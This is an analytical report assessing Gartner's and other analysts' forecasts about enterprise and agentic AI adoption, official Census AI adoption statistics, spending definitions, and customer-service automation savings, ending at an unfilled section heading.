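Gartner (2025) predicted on 25 June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner had listed the same three causes, plus poor data quality, in its generative AI forecast. The release includes a poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar in January 2025. Nineteen percent said their organization had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42 percent had invested conservatively, 8 percent had not invested, and 31 percent were waiting or unsure. The poll does not cover cancellations, so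 it can't be the source of the 40 percent figure.

A forecaster could have reached a similar number without knowing anything about agents. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma described most agentic projects at the time as early experiments or proofs of concept, and S&P Global had already reported that the average company scrapped 46 percent of its proofs of concept. Applying that rate to agents, and allowing two and a half years for companies to cancel projects, would have produced a forecast of "over 40 percent".

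It is also unclear which projects the percentage covers. Gartner complained of "agent washing", in which vendors rename chatbots and older automation tools as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real. A grader would have to decide whether cancelling a renamed chatbot counts as cancelling an agentic project. Excluding renamed products would remove many likely cancellations but also reduce the total number of projects, so the effect on the cancellation rate is unclear.

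Gartner was still using the forecast unchanged more than a year later. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) ("40 percent of agentic AI projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027, and how Gartner says to avoid it") reported a talk by the Gartner Japan analyst Hayashi at Gartner's Digital Workplace Summit on 26 August 2026.

Hayashi repeated the same three causes but explained them differently. In 2025 Verma had argued that models were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own. Hayashi said that models and agent features were improving quickly while the means of controlling them lagged. Hayashi also warned that vendors were moving from fixed fees to usage-based charges, which can make costs jump.

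Some coverage had already exaggerated the forecast, as Paul Boudreau feared. The National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027* changed "over 40 percent" to "most" and "cancelled" to "fail".

Gartner's forecast cannot be judged yet because it has about a year left to run. SnapLogic's 54 percent is a share of enterprises, not of projects, so it supports the forecast less than it appears to. Jitterbit's finding that 78 percent of AI projects deliver value leaves at most 22 percent that failed or have yet to deliver. This suggests a lower failure rate than Gartner's, although it covers all AI projects, not only agentic ones. Snowflake's *From Pilot to Profit* reports that executives expect roughly 41 percent of the agentic initiatives they sponsor to fail over the next three years, which is close to Gartner's number. They may have reached that estimate independently,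 or they may have read Gartner's forecast.

Most of these projects began as experiments, so the forecast is more likely than not to come true. Researchers could test it at the end of 2027 by asking companies how many agentic projects they had started since 2025 and how many of those they had cancelled, then totaling both counts across all companies.

### What the people answering can know

S&P Global asked respondents to answer "to the best of your knowledge", but they may not know about every project. A manager at a large company may never hear about a month-long trial run by three colleagues in another department. Small trials are also easy to forget, which lowers the reported abandonment rate, while people tend to remember expensive failures, which may raise it. The survey's margin of error of plus or minus three points doesn't account for these problems because it measures only random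 sampling error.

Some people in charge of AI projects do not know basic facts about them. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 respondents between January and April 2026, all at organizations with at least $50 million in annual revenue. About 11 percent of organizations did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. Companies that Gartner classed as low performers did not know the rate of return on 29 percent of their AI initiatives. Teradata's *Arrested Automation* reports a 12 percent gap between top executives and vice presidents over whether their organization was already operating with agentic AI. If leaders disagree about whether their organization uses AI agents, their estimates of how many it has abandoned will not be reliable.

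S&P Global also asked its abandonment question only of companies with AI in production or proof of concept. This excluded companies that had scrapped every trial and had nothing left running, which would have reported the highest abandonment rates, so the average is too low by an unknown amount.

Companies can also change what counts as a trial. *New data shows enterprise executives are strategically rebranding AI pilots in 2026* (Florez, 2026) reports that executives had backed away from the word "pilot" while experiments continued under other names. A company that calls its trial a "first phase" can end it after that phase and report no abandoned pilot. Other companies never end their trials. In the survey that IT Brief reported, 43 percent of organizations had projects stuck in pilot, and their abandonment rates may be low because nobody has made a decision.

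### What an abandoned trial costs

Gartner warns on its web page that generative AI failures "cost organizations millions", and its July 2024 release gives a range of $5 million to $20 million for deploying generative AI to transform a business model. Multiplying that range by the number of abandoned proofs of concept would overstate the losses, because most of those projects end long before a company spends that much.

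AI projects lose more money when they are terminated after deployment than before it. In the proportions that S&P Global reported, 100 energy company initiatives would include 25 terminated before deployment and 9 after it. If a trial cost $100,000 and deployment another $1 million, the early terminations would cost $2.5 million in total and the late ones $9.9 million. About a quarter of the terminated projects would then account for 80 percent of the money lost. Real costs vary widely, but a survey that reports only how many projects ended does not show this difference.

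Consultants encourage clients to accept some failures. At a CIO Dive event, Amanda Luther of BCG said that "celebrating failures on some of this matters", because letting employees test their ideas builds a habit of experimenting. Htike Htike Kyaw Soe of KPMG called trial and error normal for a new technology. Both firms earn fees whether or not the experiments succeed, but the argument is sound as long as the trials are cheap and somebody stops the bad ones.

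Gartner's 2026 survey provides some evidence that abandoning projects is compatible with good returns. Its high performers, which track returns constantly and regularly discontinue weak projects, reported positive returns on 81 percent of their AI initiatives. This result partly follows from how the group is defined, because dropping weak projects raises the average among those that remain. Slow returns also need not mean disappointment. S&P Global's energy respondents judged only 43 percent of their projects to be on course to pay for themselves within 12 months of launch, yet 40 percent of respondents said that projects had exceeded expectations for process efficiency and employee productivity.

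## Official statistics on adoption and spending

Forecasts of how soon companies will adopt AI are easier to check than forecasts of how many projects they will abandon, because analyst firms repeat their surveys and government statisticians now ask businesses whether they use AI. But in late 2025, three American surveys put adoption at 18, 41 and 78 percent, so the same forecast can look right or wrong depending on which survey it is checked against.

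### What became of the plans of 2018

In Gartner's 2018 survey, 4 percent of CIOs had deployed AI and 46 percent planned to, so half of their organizations would eventually have used it if all had followed through. The timing is unclear because Elliot's slides don't define short-term or longer-term planning in years.

In the 2019 survey, 14 percent had deployed AI. Even if every new deployer came from the 21 percent in short-term planning, only about half of that group had deployed within a year. The comparison is rough because different CIOs answered each time, and Gartner asked about a list of digital technologies in 2018 but about AI by name in 2019.

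*What CIOs Need to Know About Deploying AI* (Hillery and Lewis, 2023) gives a later figure from the same series. Shortly before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, one-third of CIOs said their organization had deployed AI, and another 15 percent expected to do so within a year. Deployment had risen by 29 points in about five years, although 46 percent of CIOs had planned to deploy in 2018. At least a third of those planners had still not deployed, and probably more, since some of the new deployers must have come from the 35 percent who had AI only "on the radar" in 2018. Gartner's 2018 headline accurately reported what CIOs intended, but as a forecast for the next two or three years it would have been far too optimistic.

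Gartner's 2019 figure of 37 percent counted short-term plans as implementation, but SiliconANGLE's *Enterprise adoption of AI has tripled in the last year, Gartner says* (2019) reported it as the share of enterprises that "have now implemented AI". Comparing that figure with the one-third in Hillery and Lewis's article would suggest that companies had been giving up on AI, when the share with AI deployed had in fact more than doubled from 14 percent.

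CIOs and their colleagues were just as hopeful about the number of projects. Gartner (2019) reported in July that organizations had an average of four AI projects and expected to have 35 in 2022. The announcement lists increases of six projects within a year and another 15 within three years, which would bring the total to only 25, so Gartner probably left out one year's increase. Later deployment rates don't show whether organizations reached 35 projects, because they count organizations, not projects.

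### The Census Bureau's series

The US Census Bureau runs the most useful official series, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks it sends the survey to 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, so it contacts each firm every twelve weeks. Since September 2023 the bureau has asked whether the business used AI in the last two weeks, and whether it expects to within six months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, puts the average number of responses at about 20,000 per survey in late 2025. The sample is large and well chosen, but only about one firm in ten responded.

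*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts AI adoption at 3.7 percent in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked companies about using AI "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped to about 18 percent within weeks, although companies' use of AI had barely changed. Under the new wording, the rate grew from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied.

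Small movements in this series have misled people. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart headed "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The programmer Willison (2026) rebuilt the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate had slipped from about 14 to 12 percent in the summer of 2025. Under the survey question's broader wording, it was around 30 percent in February 2026 and 40.7 percent by October. The new wording explains part of the increase since 2025 but not the ten-point rise during 2026, so the dip was not the start of a decline.

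On 19 October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, to comply with an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9 percent of businesses now answer "do not know", up from 10 to 11 percent at the end of 2025 by Allen's count. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise, which could also reflect the fact that successive surveys go to different firms. A better test would compare each firm's answer with the one it gave twelve weeks earlier, when the question still said AI. Until someone does that, graders should rely on the 24.6 percent from early October.

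### Counting firms and counting workers

According to Allen, researchers who compared 16 surveys found that estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 percent. Estimates from the three surveys Allen examined for late 2025 are further apart, most obviously because the surveys count different things. The Census Bureau counts firms. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals, 41 percent of whom used generative AI for work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asks business executives, and it estimates that 78 percent of the workforce is employed at firms that use AI.

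A hypothetical country shows how much weighting firms by employment alone can change an adoption rate. It has 100 firms and 1,800 workers. Ten large firms employ 90 people each and 90 small firms employ ten each, so the large firms employ half of all workers. If nine large firms and 18 small ones use AI, the adoption rate is 27 percent when every firm counts equally and 55 percent when firms are weighted by employment.

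- Among firms, 27 of 100 use AI, or 27 percent.
- Among large firms, nine of ten do, or 90 percent.
- The firms that use AI employ 810 people at large firms and 180 at small ones, which is 990 of 1,800 workers, or 55 percent.
- If half of the staff at those firms use AI themselves, 495 workers do, or 27.5 percent.

In this country, a forecast that more than 80 percent of "enterprises" will use AI is correct if "enterprises" means large firms, but more than 50 percentage points too high if it means all firms.

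The American economy is even more lopsided. Combining Allen's figures for the size of firms with the October 2026 rates that Willison charted gives this picture:

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

These rates average about 23 percent when every firm counts equally and about 34 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, makes the same comparison with the bureau's own records for the winter of 2025–26 and gets 18 percent and 32 percent, respectively.

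Allen thinks the estimates disagree probably mainly because the surveys count different things and reach different mixes of firms. That explains much of the gap between the firm and worker estimates, but only part of the gap between the Census and Atlanta figures. Weighting by employment raises the Census rate by 14 points, while the Atlanta figure of 78 percent is 60 points above the Census rate of 18 percent. Even the largest size class in the table, measured almost a year later, is at only 40.7 percent. The remaining difference must come from how the questions are asked, who receives them and who chooses to reply.

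### What counts as use

The Census Bureau's change of wording in November 2025 is a natural experiment on how the survey question affects measured AI adoption. Allen compared the old and new rates by industry. The rate rose by 10.6 points (47 percent) among professional services firms, such as law practices and consultancies, and by 7.5 points (159 percent) in manufacturing. The proportional increase may have been smaller in professional services because a consultancy's product is documents and analysis, so AI that writes them already counted as "producing goods or services". A furniture factory that used a chatbot only for marketing would have said no to the old question and yes to the new one.

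The time period also matters, because a company that used AI for its annual budget in March would answer no to a question about the last two weeks of October. The bureau worded its original question conservatively to capture significant use, and Allen suggests that respondents may still read the broader question as asking about more substantial use than other surveys cover. Respondents may not know what their colleagues do, but that explains little, because the rate would have been about 29 percent even if every firm that answered "do not know" in late 2025 had been using AI.

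Executives may instead overstate AI use. Allen notes that they may feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency, although nobody has measured how large this effect is. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI. The Atlanta survey appears to be the American part of the same project, so the two high figures are not independent. Both may be accurate if use is defined broadly. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but on average for only an hour and a half a week.

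Many workers and firms also use AI only lightly. Allen reports that 41 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. The bureau's working paper, as *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* summarizes it, found that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. About 8 percent of all American firms therefore used it in more than three.

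Adoption can also be measured by payments. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The Census rate for that month was under 25 percent. Firms do not usually pay for software they don't use, so the gap may reflect differences in which firms were counted. The payment data appear to come from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards. If so, "all businesses" means Ramp's customers, who are unlikely to resemble the typical American firm with fewer than five employees.

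*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April. The interviews covered the share of staff using AI, how often they used it and how much the company spent on it. Questions like these can distinguish a firm with one employee who uses AI from a firm that relies on it, which a yes-or-no question cannot do.

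### Generative AI at 80 percent of enterprises

Gartner (2023) predicted in October 2023 that more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI models or APIs, or deployed applications with generative AI in production, by 2026, up from less than 5 percent in 2023. Under this wording, a company that had used a model only once would count.

Even the starting point of "less than 5 percent" is uncertain. Six days after giving that figure, Gartner (2023) published a survey in which 9 percent of CIOs had already deployed generative AI. In another survey, from the last quarter of 2023, Gartner (2024) found that 29 percent of 644 respondents in the United States, Germany and Britain had deployed it and were using it. Gartner gives the same starting point for AI agents in business applications in 2025 and for synthetic customer data in 2023, so the phrase may mean "hardly any" rather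 than a measured share.

Some retellings also failed to present Gartner's figure as a forecast. Greenberg, on the technology site DIGIT, attributed the 80 percent to "a survey from Gartner", though companies could not yet have reported what they had done by 2026.

The deadline is as ambiguous as "by 2020" was, and "enterprises" could mean any business or only large ones. The 2,457 CIOs in Gartner's October 2023 survey represented about $12.5 trillion in revenue and public budgets, or some $5 billion each. If those are the enterprises Gartner had in mind, a bakery with four employees shouldn't count against the forecast. The available evidence covers several readings:

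| Source | Group and definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | US firms that used any AI in the last two weeks, autumn 2026 | 24.6% |
| Willison | US firms with at least 250 employees, same question | 40.7% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Very large US firms in information, finance and professional services, winter 2025–26 | 50–60% |
| Allen | US workers whose firms use language models, late 2025 | 54% |
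| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that actively use any AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Respondents reporting regular use of AI in at least one business function | nearly 90% |

If "enterprises" means all businesses, the forecast was badly wrong. The Census rate covers all AI, so the share using generative AI in the same two weeks can be no higher. The forecast was also wrong for firms with at least 250 employees, if only current use counts. It probably came true among the large organizations that take part in consultants' surveys. McKinsey's figure is above 80 percent, though it also covers all AI. Challapally and colleagues found workers using personal chatbot accounts at more than 90 percent of the companies they studied, which might count as the company having "used" a model.

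Gartner's prediction is best judged as partly correct. Gartner was right that generative AI would spread from almost nowhere to most big organizations within about three years, which few people would have expected in early 2022. But the 80 percent figure holds only under definitions of "enterprise" and "used" that favour the prediction.

A companion forecast in Gartner's *What Generative AI Means for Business* did worse. It predicted that by 2026, 75 percent of businesses would use generative AI to create synthetic customer data, meaning artificial records that resemble those of real customers. Only a quarter of American businesses report using AI for anything. In S&P Global's survey of late 2024, 47 percent of organizations already using generative AI said it had provided value by generating synthetic data for testing, analysis or training, but that figure covers all kinds of synthetic data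 and excludes organizations without generative AI. Gartner's forecast could be right only for an unusually advanced group of businesses.

### Agents in 40 percent of business applications

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40 percent of enterprise applications, such as payroll and sales software, would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent. That deadline is less than four weeks away. Gartner says these agents can carry out complex tasks from start to finish, and gives the example of an agent that scans network traffic for attacks and begins a response.

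Gartner revised the announcement on 5 September 2025. A note at the top gives the date but does not list the changes, which can be found by comparing the announcement with earlier copies. Gartner (2025) first predicted the 40 percent "by 2026", and the update changed this to "by the end of 2026", which removed an ambiguity. Other changes weakened the claims. In the version that IT-Online published, Gartner predicted that almost every enterprise application would have an embedded AI assistant by the end of 2025, and it later changed this to "most" applications.

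The revised announcement still contains two versions of the main forecast. Gartner first states that 40 percent of applications "will be integrated" with agents, then later that "up to 40%" will include them. If the true share turns out to be 12 percent, the first version is wrong by 28 points and the second is correct, because "up to 40 percent" covers everything from zero to 40. Gartner's headline used the plain 40 percent, so a grader should grade that version.

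No one appears to have published a count of applications with agents, and a count would be hard to do well. Gartner has warned that vendors relabel assistants as agents, so product brochures are no use as evidence. An auditor would also have to decide whether a large accounting suite counts the same as a scheduling tool with 50 customers. The sample should include only applications that existed in August 2025, because new products built around agents would otherwise raise the percentage even if no older application had changed.

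It is too early to judge the forecast. It could come true even if companies cancel over 40 percent of their agentic projects by the end of 2027, as Gartner predicts, because vendors can add agents to their software that no customers switch on. Gartner (2024) had previously forecast that more than 80 percent of independent software vendors would embed generative AI capabilities by 2026, after finding that 83 percent of 459 technology and service providers had deployed or were piloting generative AI in their own organizations. Vendors were therefore already familiar with the technology, but an assistant that drafts text is much easier to add than an agent that completes a job.

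The announcement also included a warning that executives at software companies had three to six months to settle their agent strategy or risk falling behind. That period ended no later than February 2026. The warning is probably best read as advice, since nobody could tell afterwards which companies had missed the deadline.

### Companies' forecasts of their own use

Survey respondents also make forecasts, and repeated surveys allow a direct check of them because the same organization later asks a similar group the same question.

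In November and December 2023, 47 percent of organizations investing in AI told S&P Global they expected to deploy generative AI by the fourth quarter of 2024. When S&P Global surveyed such organizations again in October and November 2024, 60 percent had deployed it. Sampling error accounts for only around four points of the 13-point difference.

The forecast error looks larger when measured from the starting point. In late 2023, 41 percent of organizations had already adopted generative AI, 13 percent throughout the organization and 28 percent in some departments or projects. Respondents as a group therefore expected adoption to rise by about six points, but it rose by 19, roughly three times as much.

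CIOs in 2018 overestimated how much AI they would adopt, while companies in 2023 underestimated it. One reason may be that in 2018 an AI project usually required a company's own data and specialists, and more than half of organizations rated their data skills as limited. By 2024 a company could buy a subscription instead. S&P Global also points out that suppliers had quickly built generative AI into software that companies already owned. An organization can therefore start using AI through a software update, and few managers would have included their suppliers' updates in their forecasts.

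The CIOs in Gartner's October 2023 survey were closer. Nine percent had deployed generative AI and 55 percent planned to within 24 months. If they all had, 64 percent would have deployed it by October 2025. S&P Global's figure of 60 percent is from a year before that date, but it covers only organizations that invest in AI, so it is not a strict test.

The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and their answers have been accurate so far. In early 2025, around 9 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and Allen found that actual use matched this by the end of June. A forecast of no change from the previous September, when the rate was about 6 percent, would have been too low.

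The bureau's change of wording began a new series, which allows another test of firms' expectations. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI and 21 percent expected to within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a rate of 19.8 percent on 3 May. A straight line between that rate and the 24.6 percent of early October gives about 21.5 percent at the end of June, so the expectation was right to within a point. By spring, firms' expectations had become too low. The share expecting to use AI within six months never exceeded 23 percent between December and May, and actual use passed that level by October.

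Six months is much shorter than the three or more years that most analyst forecasts cover, and a firm that expects to use AI in June may have signed the contract in January. Still, the record suggests a simple improvement for analysts. Gartner surveys thousands of CIOs every year and could publish, with each new set of plans, how many of the previous year's planners had deployed on time.

### The 22 percent that scaled

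In September 2026, Gartner announced that only 22 percent of the organizations in its survey from early that year had "successfully scaled AI across multiple business units" or become what it calls AI-first. This is consistent with the high adoption rates, which include companies that use AI in only one department, such as a manufacturer whose marketing staff use it every day.

This Gartner figure also changed as soon as others reported it. Kitson (2026), in *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully*, gave 22 percent in the text but rounded it up to a quarter in the headline. This three-point increase is harmless compared with most of the alterations to the failure figures.

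Gartner's 2021 and 2026 surveys cannot show whether wide use of AI has grown or shrunk. Gartner (2022) quoted its analyst Erick Brethenoux as saying that a third of organizations were applying AI across several business units, which is higher than the 22 percent in the 2026 survey. However, the earlier survey included only organizations that had deployed AI or intended to within three years, while the 2026 survey selected organizations by revenue. If 60 percent of all organizations had met the 2021 condition, a third of them would be 20 percent of the total, close to the 2026 figure. The 2026 survey's phrase "successfully scaled" is also stricter than "applying". Gartner's use of "only" to describe the 22 percent reflects its expectations more than any trend.

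### Spending forecasts and their definitions

Spending forecasts, like adoption rates, can be hard to grade even though they are in dollars, because a total for "AI spending" depends heavily on what it includes. Suppose a cloud company buys servers for $100 million and rents them to a bank for $130 million, and the bank runs its fraud detector on them. AI spending could be $100 million, $130 million or, if the forecaster counts both purchases, $230 million. Changing the definition can therefore more than double the reported market even if actual spending stays the same.

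Dividing a spending forecast by one plus its growth rate gives the implied spending for the previous year. If that figure jumps between two forecasts, a reader has reason to suspect that the category has been broadened. Gartner's two forecasts of worldwide IT spending for 2026, a total that includes AI, imply 2025 spending of $5.55 trillion (6.15 ÷ 1.108) in the earlier one and $5.56 trillion (6.31 ÷ 1.135) in the later one, which are the same apart from rounding. Gartner therefore seems to have kept its definition and its estimate for 2025, and raised only its expectations for 2026.

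Gartner revised its growth forecast by 2.7 points during the year it was forecasting, even though it had vendors' sales data. Ten-year forecasts with no sales history need a much wider margin of error. In its August 2025 announcement about agents, Gartner also predicted that agentic AI would drive about 30 percent of enterprise application software revenue by 2035, or more than $450 billion, up from 2 percent in 2025. Ten days later, it kept the same numbers but changed "will" to "could" and called the projection its best case.

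Those numbers imply total application revenue of about $1.5 trillion in 2035. The forecast also depends on what "drive" means. If a sales program costs $100 a month per user, and $20 of that is for an optional agent, the agentic revenue could be $20 or, if customers chose the program because of its agent, the full $100. Unless Gartner keeps to one rule for the whole decade, the same sales could make the 2035 forecast right or wrong by a factor of five.

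Buyers' own estimates are no more reliable. In the 2026 survey, leaders of corporate functions such as finance and marketing reported spending an average of 12 percent of their budgets on AI in 2025, and 85 percent planned to spend more in 2026. Those who gave a figure had to decide how much of the software they already paid for to count as AI spending. For example, if an accounting software supplier had added an AI assistant and raised its price by 10 percent, a finance chief could have counted the whole subscription, only the increase, or nothing.

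## Customer service forecasts and what companies deployed

Customer service is a good test of analyst predictions because Gartner has made forecasts about it since 2011 and regularly surveys both customers and managers. Service departments also put a median of 12 percent of their 2025 budgets into AI, the highest share among ten business functions in a survey of 1,303 senior leaders (Gartner, 2026). However, most of the later data also comes from Gartner, so the firm's forecasts are often checked against its own data.

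Much of this work happens in contact centres, which answer customers' calls, chats and emails. The industry calls the people who work there "agents", which is awkward now that software has the same name. Gartner's main forecasts are these:

| Made in | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Customers will manage 85% of their dealings with a company without a human | 2020 |
| 2015 | One-third of service interactions will still need a human | 2017 |
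| 2018 | 25% of service operations will use virtual assistants | 2020 |
| 2022 | AI will cut contact-centre labour costs by $80 billion and automate one in ten human agents' interactions | 2026 |
| March 2025 | Agentic AI will resolve 80% of common issues and cut operating costs by 30% | 2029 |
| June 2025 | Half of the organizations expecting large cuts in service staff will drop those plans | 2027 |
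| January 2026 | Resolving an issue with generative AI will cost more than $3 | 2030 |
| February 2026 | Half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire | 2027 |

### Customers who still phoned

The 85 percent forecast seems to come from a brochure for a 2011 Gartner event, and its wording varied from the start. In May of that year, The Mighty Copywriter's *In the Year 2020* (2011), a marketing blog post, said corporate buyers would manage 85 percent of their supplier relationships without a salesperson. Subramaniam (2017), in *6 best practices for thriving in the 'post-human' customer service age*, wrote that Gartner had "recently stated" the figure, by then six years old, and applied it to customers and humans in general. Subramaniam was a marketing executive at eGain, which sells customer service software. A year later, Future Agenda's *Human touch* (2018) said "over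 85% of customer relationships" would involve no human contact at all. That is a much stronger claim, because a customer who checks a bank balance online 85 times and phones 15 times manages 85 percent of the dealings alone but still has some human contact.

The forecast may well have come true if every balance check counts, but it was far off for customers with a problem to solve. Gartner (2019) reported that only 9 percent of customers had resolved their issues completely through self-service, such as a website or app. In 2020, the forecast's deadline year, the pandemic began, and more than 40 percent of service leaders received more contacts than they had projected, according to Gartner (2021). By December 2023, customers were fully resolving 14 percent of issues in self-service and only 36 percent of the ones they called "very simple", according to Gartner (2024).

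Gartner (2015) estimated that nearly 60 percent of customer service interactions needed a human in 2014 and expected a third to need one by 2017. The forecast counted interactions, which are much easier to automate than issues. Suppose ten customers look for help on a company's website and nine of them then phone. Nine of the 19 interactions, or 47 percent, need a human. If the company adds a chatbot and all ten customers try it before the same nine phone, the share falls to nine in 29, or 31 percent. The forecast would then have come true, although the company received just as many calls and its customers spent longer looking for help.

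Gartner did better at predicting what companies would install. In 2018 it forecast that a quarter of service operations would use virtual assistants by 2020, up from under 2 percent. Gartner (2019) found in March of that year that 37 percent of 452 service leaders were already piloting or using AI bots and virtual assistants. Pilots inflate that figure, but the forecast was probably about right. Customers were less keen. According to BizTechReports' *Only 8% of Customers Used a Chatbot*, 8 percent of customers had used a chatbot in their most recent service contact, and only a quarter of those would use it again.

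Gartner has also made several forecasts about "machine customers", devices or programs that ask for service on a person's behalf. In 2015 it expected internet-connected devices to start 5 percent of service cases by 2018, up from 0.02 percent. In 2023 it expected machine customers to account for 20 percent of incoming contacts by 2026. Gartner's *Customer Service Leaders Should Strategically Integrate Agentic AI to Enhance Efficiency* (2025) put the share at half of all service requests by 2030. Nobody appears to have published a count for any of these forecasts.

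### Rebuilding the $80 billion

Gartner (2022) predicted on 31 August that conversational AI, meaning chatbots and voicebots, would reduce contact-centre labour costs by $80 billion in 2026. It reported that there were about 17 million human agents worldwide and that AI was automating an estimated 1.6 percent of their interactions, a share it expected to reach 10 percent by 2026. It did not publish the remaining input, the cost of an agent, but readers can work it out from these figures.

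Ten percent of the work of 17 million agents equals the work of 1.7 million, so a saving of $80 billion implies that each agent costs about $47,000 a year. If Gartner counted only the increase from 1.6 percent, the implied cost is about $56,000. The lower figure is believable for an American company. In Gartner's 2019 poll, a live contact cost an average of $8.01, so an agent who costs $47,000 would handle roughly 5,900 contacts a year, or 25 per working day.

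That figure is hard to believe as a world average, because many of the 17 million agents work in countries with much lower wages, such as India and the Philippines. Gartner (2026) itself says that many offshore agents serving consumers cost less than $3 per resolution. At 5,900 contacts a year, that is under $18,000 per agent. If the world average were $20,000, automating a tenth of the work would save $34 billion.

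Gartner may have reached $80 billion by including partial automation. It estimated that AI could save up to a third of the time on a call by collecting the customer's name, policy number and reason for calling. At $20,000 per agent, an $80 billion saving requires freeing 23.5 percent of all agents' time. Fully automating one interaction in ten and saving a third of the time on another 40 percent would nearly be enough. But AI would then have to be used in half of the world's service contacts within four years, and Gartner warned in the same press release of "measured adoption" for the first two.

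The best 2026 data on staffing comes from a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports that 21 percent of their organizations had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 percent over the previous 18 months. If those organizations are of typical size, the cuts amount to about 3.5 percent of all agents, or 600,000 of Gartner's estimated 17 million.

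| Work saved | At $47,000 per agent | At $20,000 per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2026: 10% of interactions | $80 billion | $34 billion |
| Reported cuts: 3.5% of agents | $28 billion | $12 billion |

Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May and found that AI spending had risen by 38 percent while total service budgets had risen by 2 percent. If AI started at 12 percent of the budget, the increase took up 4.6 percent of the old total, and spending on everything else fell by about 3 percent. Gartner's figures imply a wage bill of $800 billion, so a 3 percent fall would be $24 billion, assuming the whole cut came out of wages. Because AI spending rose by more than other spending fell, a cut in labour costs was not a net saving.

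These estimates are rough, and they leave out cuts made before 2025 and savings from people whom companies never hired. In the 2026 survey, 45 percent of leaders reported a hiring freeze, and a contact centre that handles 10 percent more calls with the same staff has avoided adding about a tenth to its labour costs. Gartner did not say whether it meant a fall in actual costs or a saving against what costs would otherwise have been. The forecast looks wrong by a factor of about three to seven on the first reading, and nobody can check it on the second because nobody knows what companies would have spent.

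The forecast of one interaction in ten also looks too high. In a survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, Gartner found that use of company chatbots was statistically unchanged since 2022, although the forecast called for a sixfold expansion of AI starting that year. The survey may have missed some growth in voicebots and behind-the-scenes automation. Customers were about three times as likely to use third-party generative AI, such as a general chatbot, for a service problem as they were to use a company's chatbot. If a customer asks a general chatbot how to reset a router instead of phoning, the company saves money, but not because of anything installed in its contact centre.

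Some sources quote the figure without this context. CallSphere's *Contact Center AI* (2026), a post from a company that sells AI phone agents, dates the forecast to January 2026 and describes it as "a measurement of savings already accumulating". Gartner made the forecast more than three years earlier, three months before ChatGPT came out.

### Klarna and the limits of a case

Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is the example people usually give of a company that moved too fast. According to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive, it committed fully to AI for customer service in 2024 and partly reversed its plans a year later, emphasizing that customers could always reach a person. Gartner analyst Emily Potosky cited such cases as a reason not to rush, warning that companies that cut staff quickly may not be able to sustain the cuts.

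Klarna's case shows that a large consumer company can hand much of its customer service to AI and then find a reason to bring people back. The reversal was partial, though, and a company can rehire some staff while still automating far more than it did before. The case would therefore support both a forecast of reversals and a forecast of growing automation.

Claims about how many conversations an AI system "handled" need the same care. If a bot receives 100 chats and passes 30 to a person, the company could say that it handled 70 percent. Contact centres call this measure containment, a term Gartner used in its 2022 forecast. But if 20 of the other 70 customers phone the next day and ten give up, the bot resolved only 40 chats. To judge a deployment, an outsider would need to know how many customers came back with the same problem, and how many people worked on service before and after,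 including those employed by contractors.

Even a dozen well-measured cases would not show how common success or reversal is, because press coverage is selective. Customer Experience Dive points out that headlines favour splashy "humans out, bots in" experiments, while many organizations find that AI takes over small tasks, which is enough to absorb growth but not to replace the staff. Reversals also attract coverage. TechSpot's *Half of companies planning to replace customer service with AI* notes that some high-profile companies were still going ahead with plans to lay off thousands of service workers, but a company whose plan works for three years may get no further coverage.

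### How many companies cut staff

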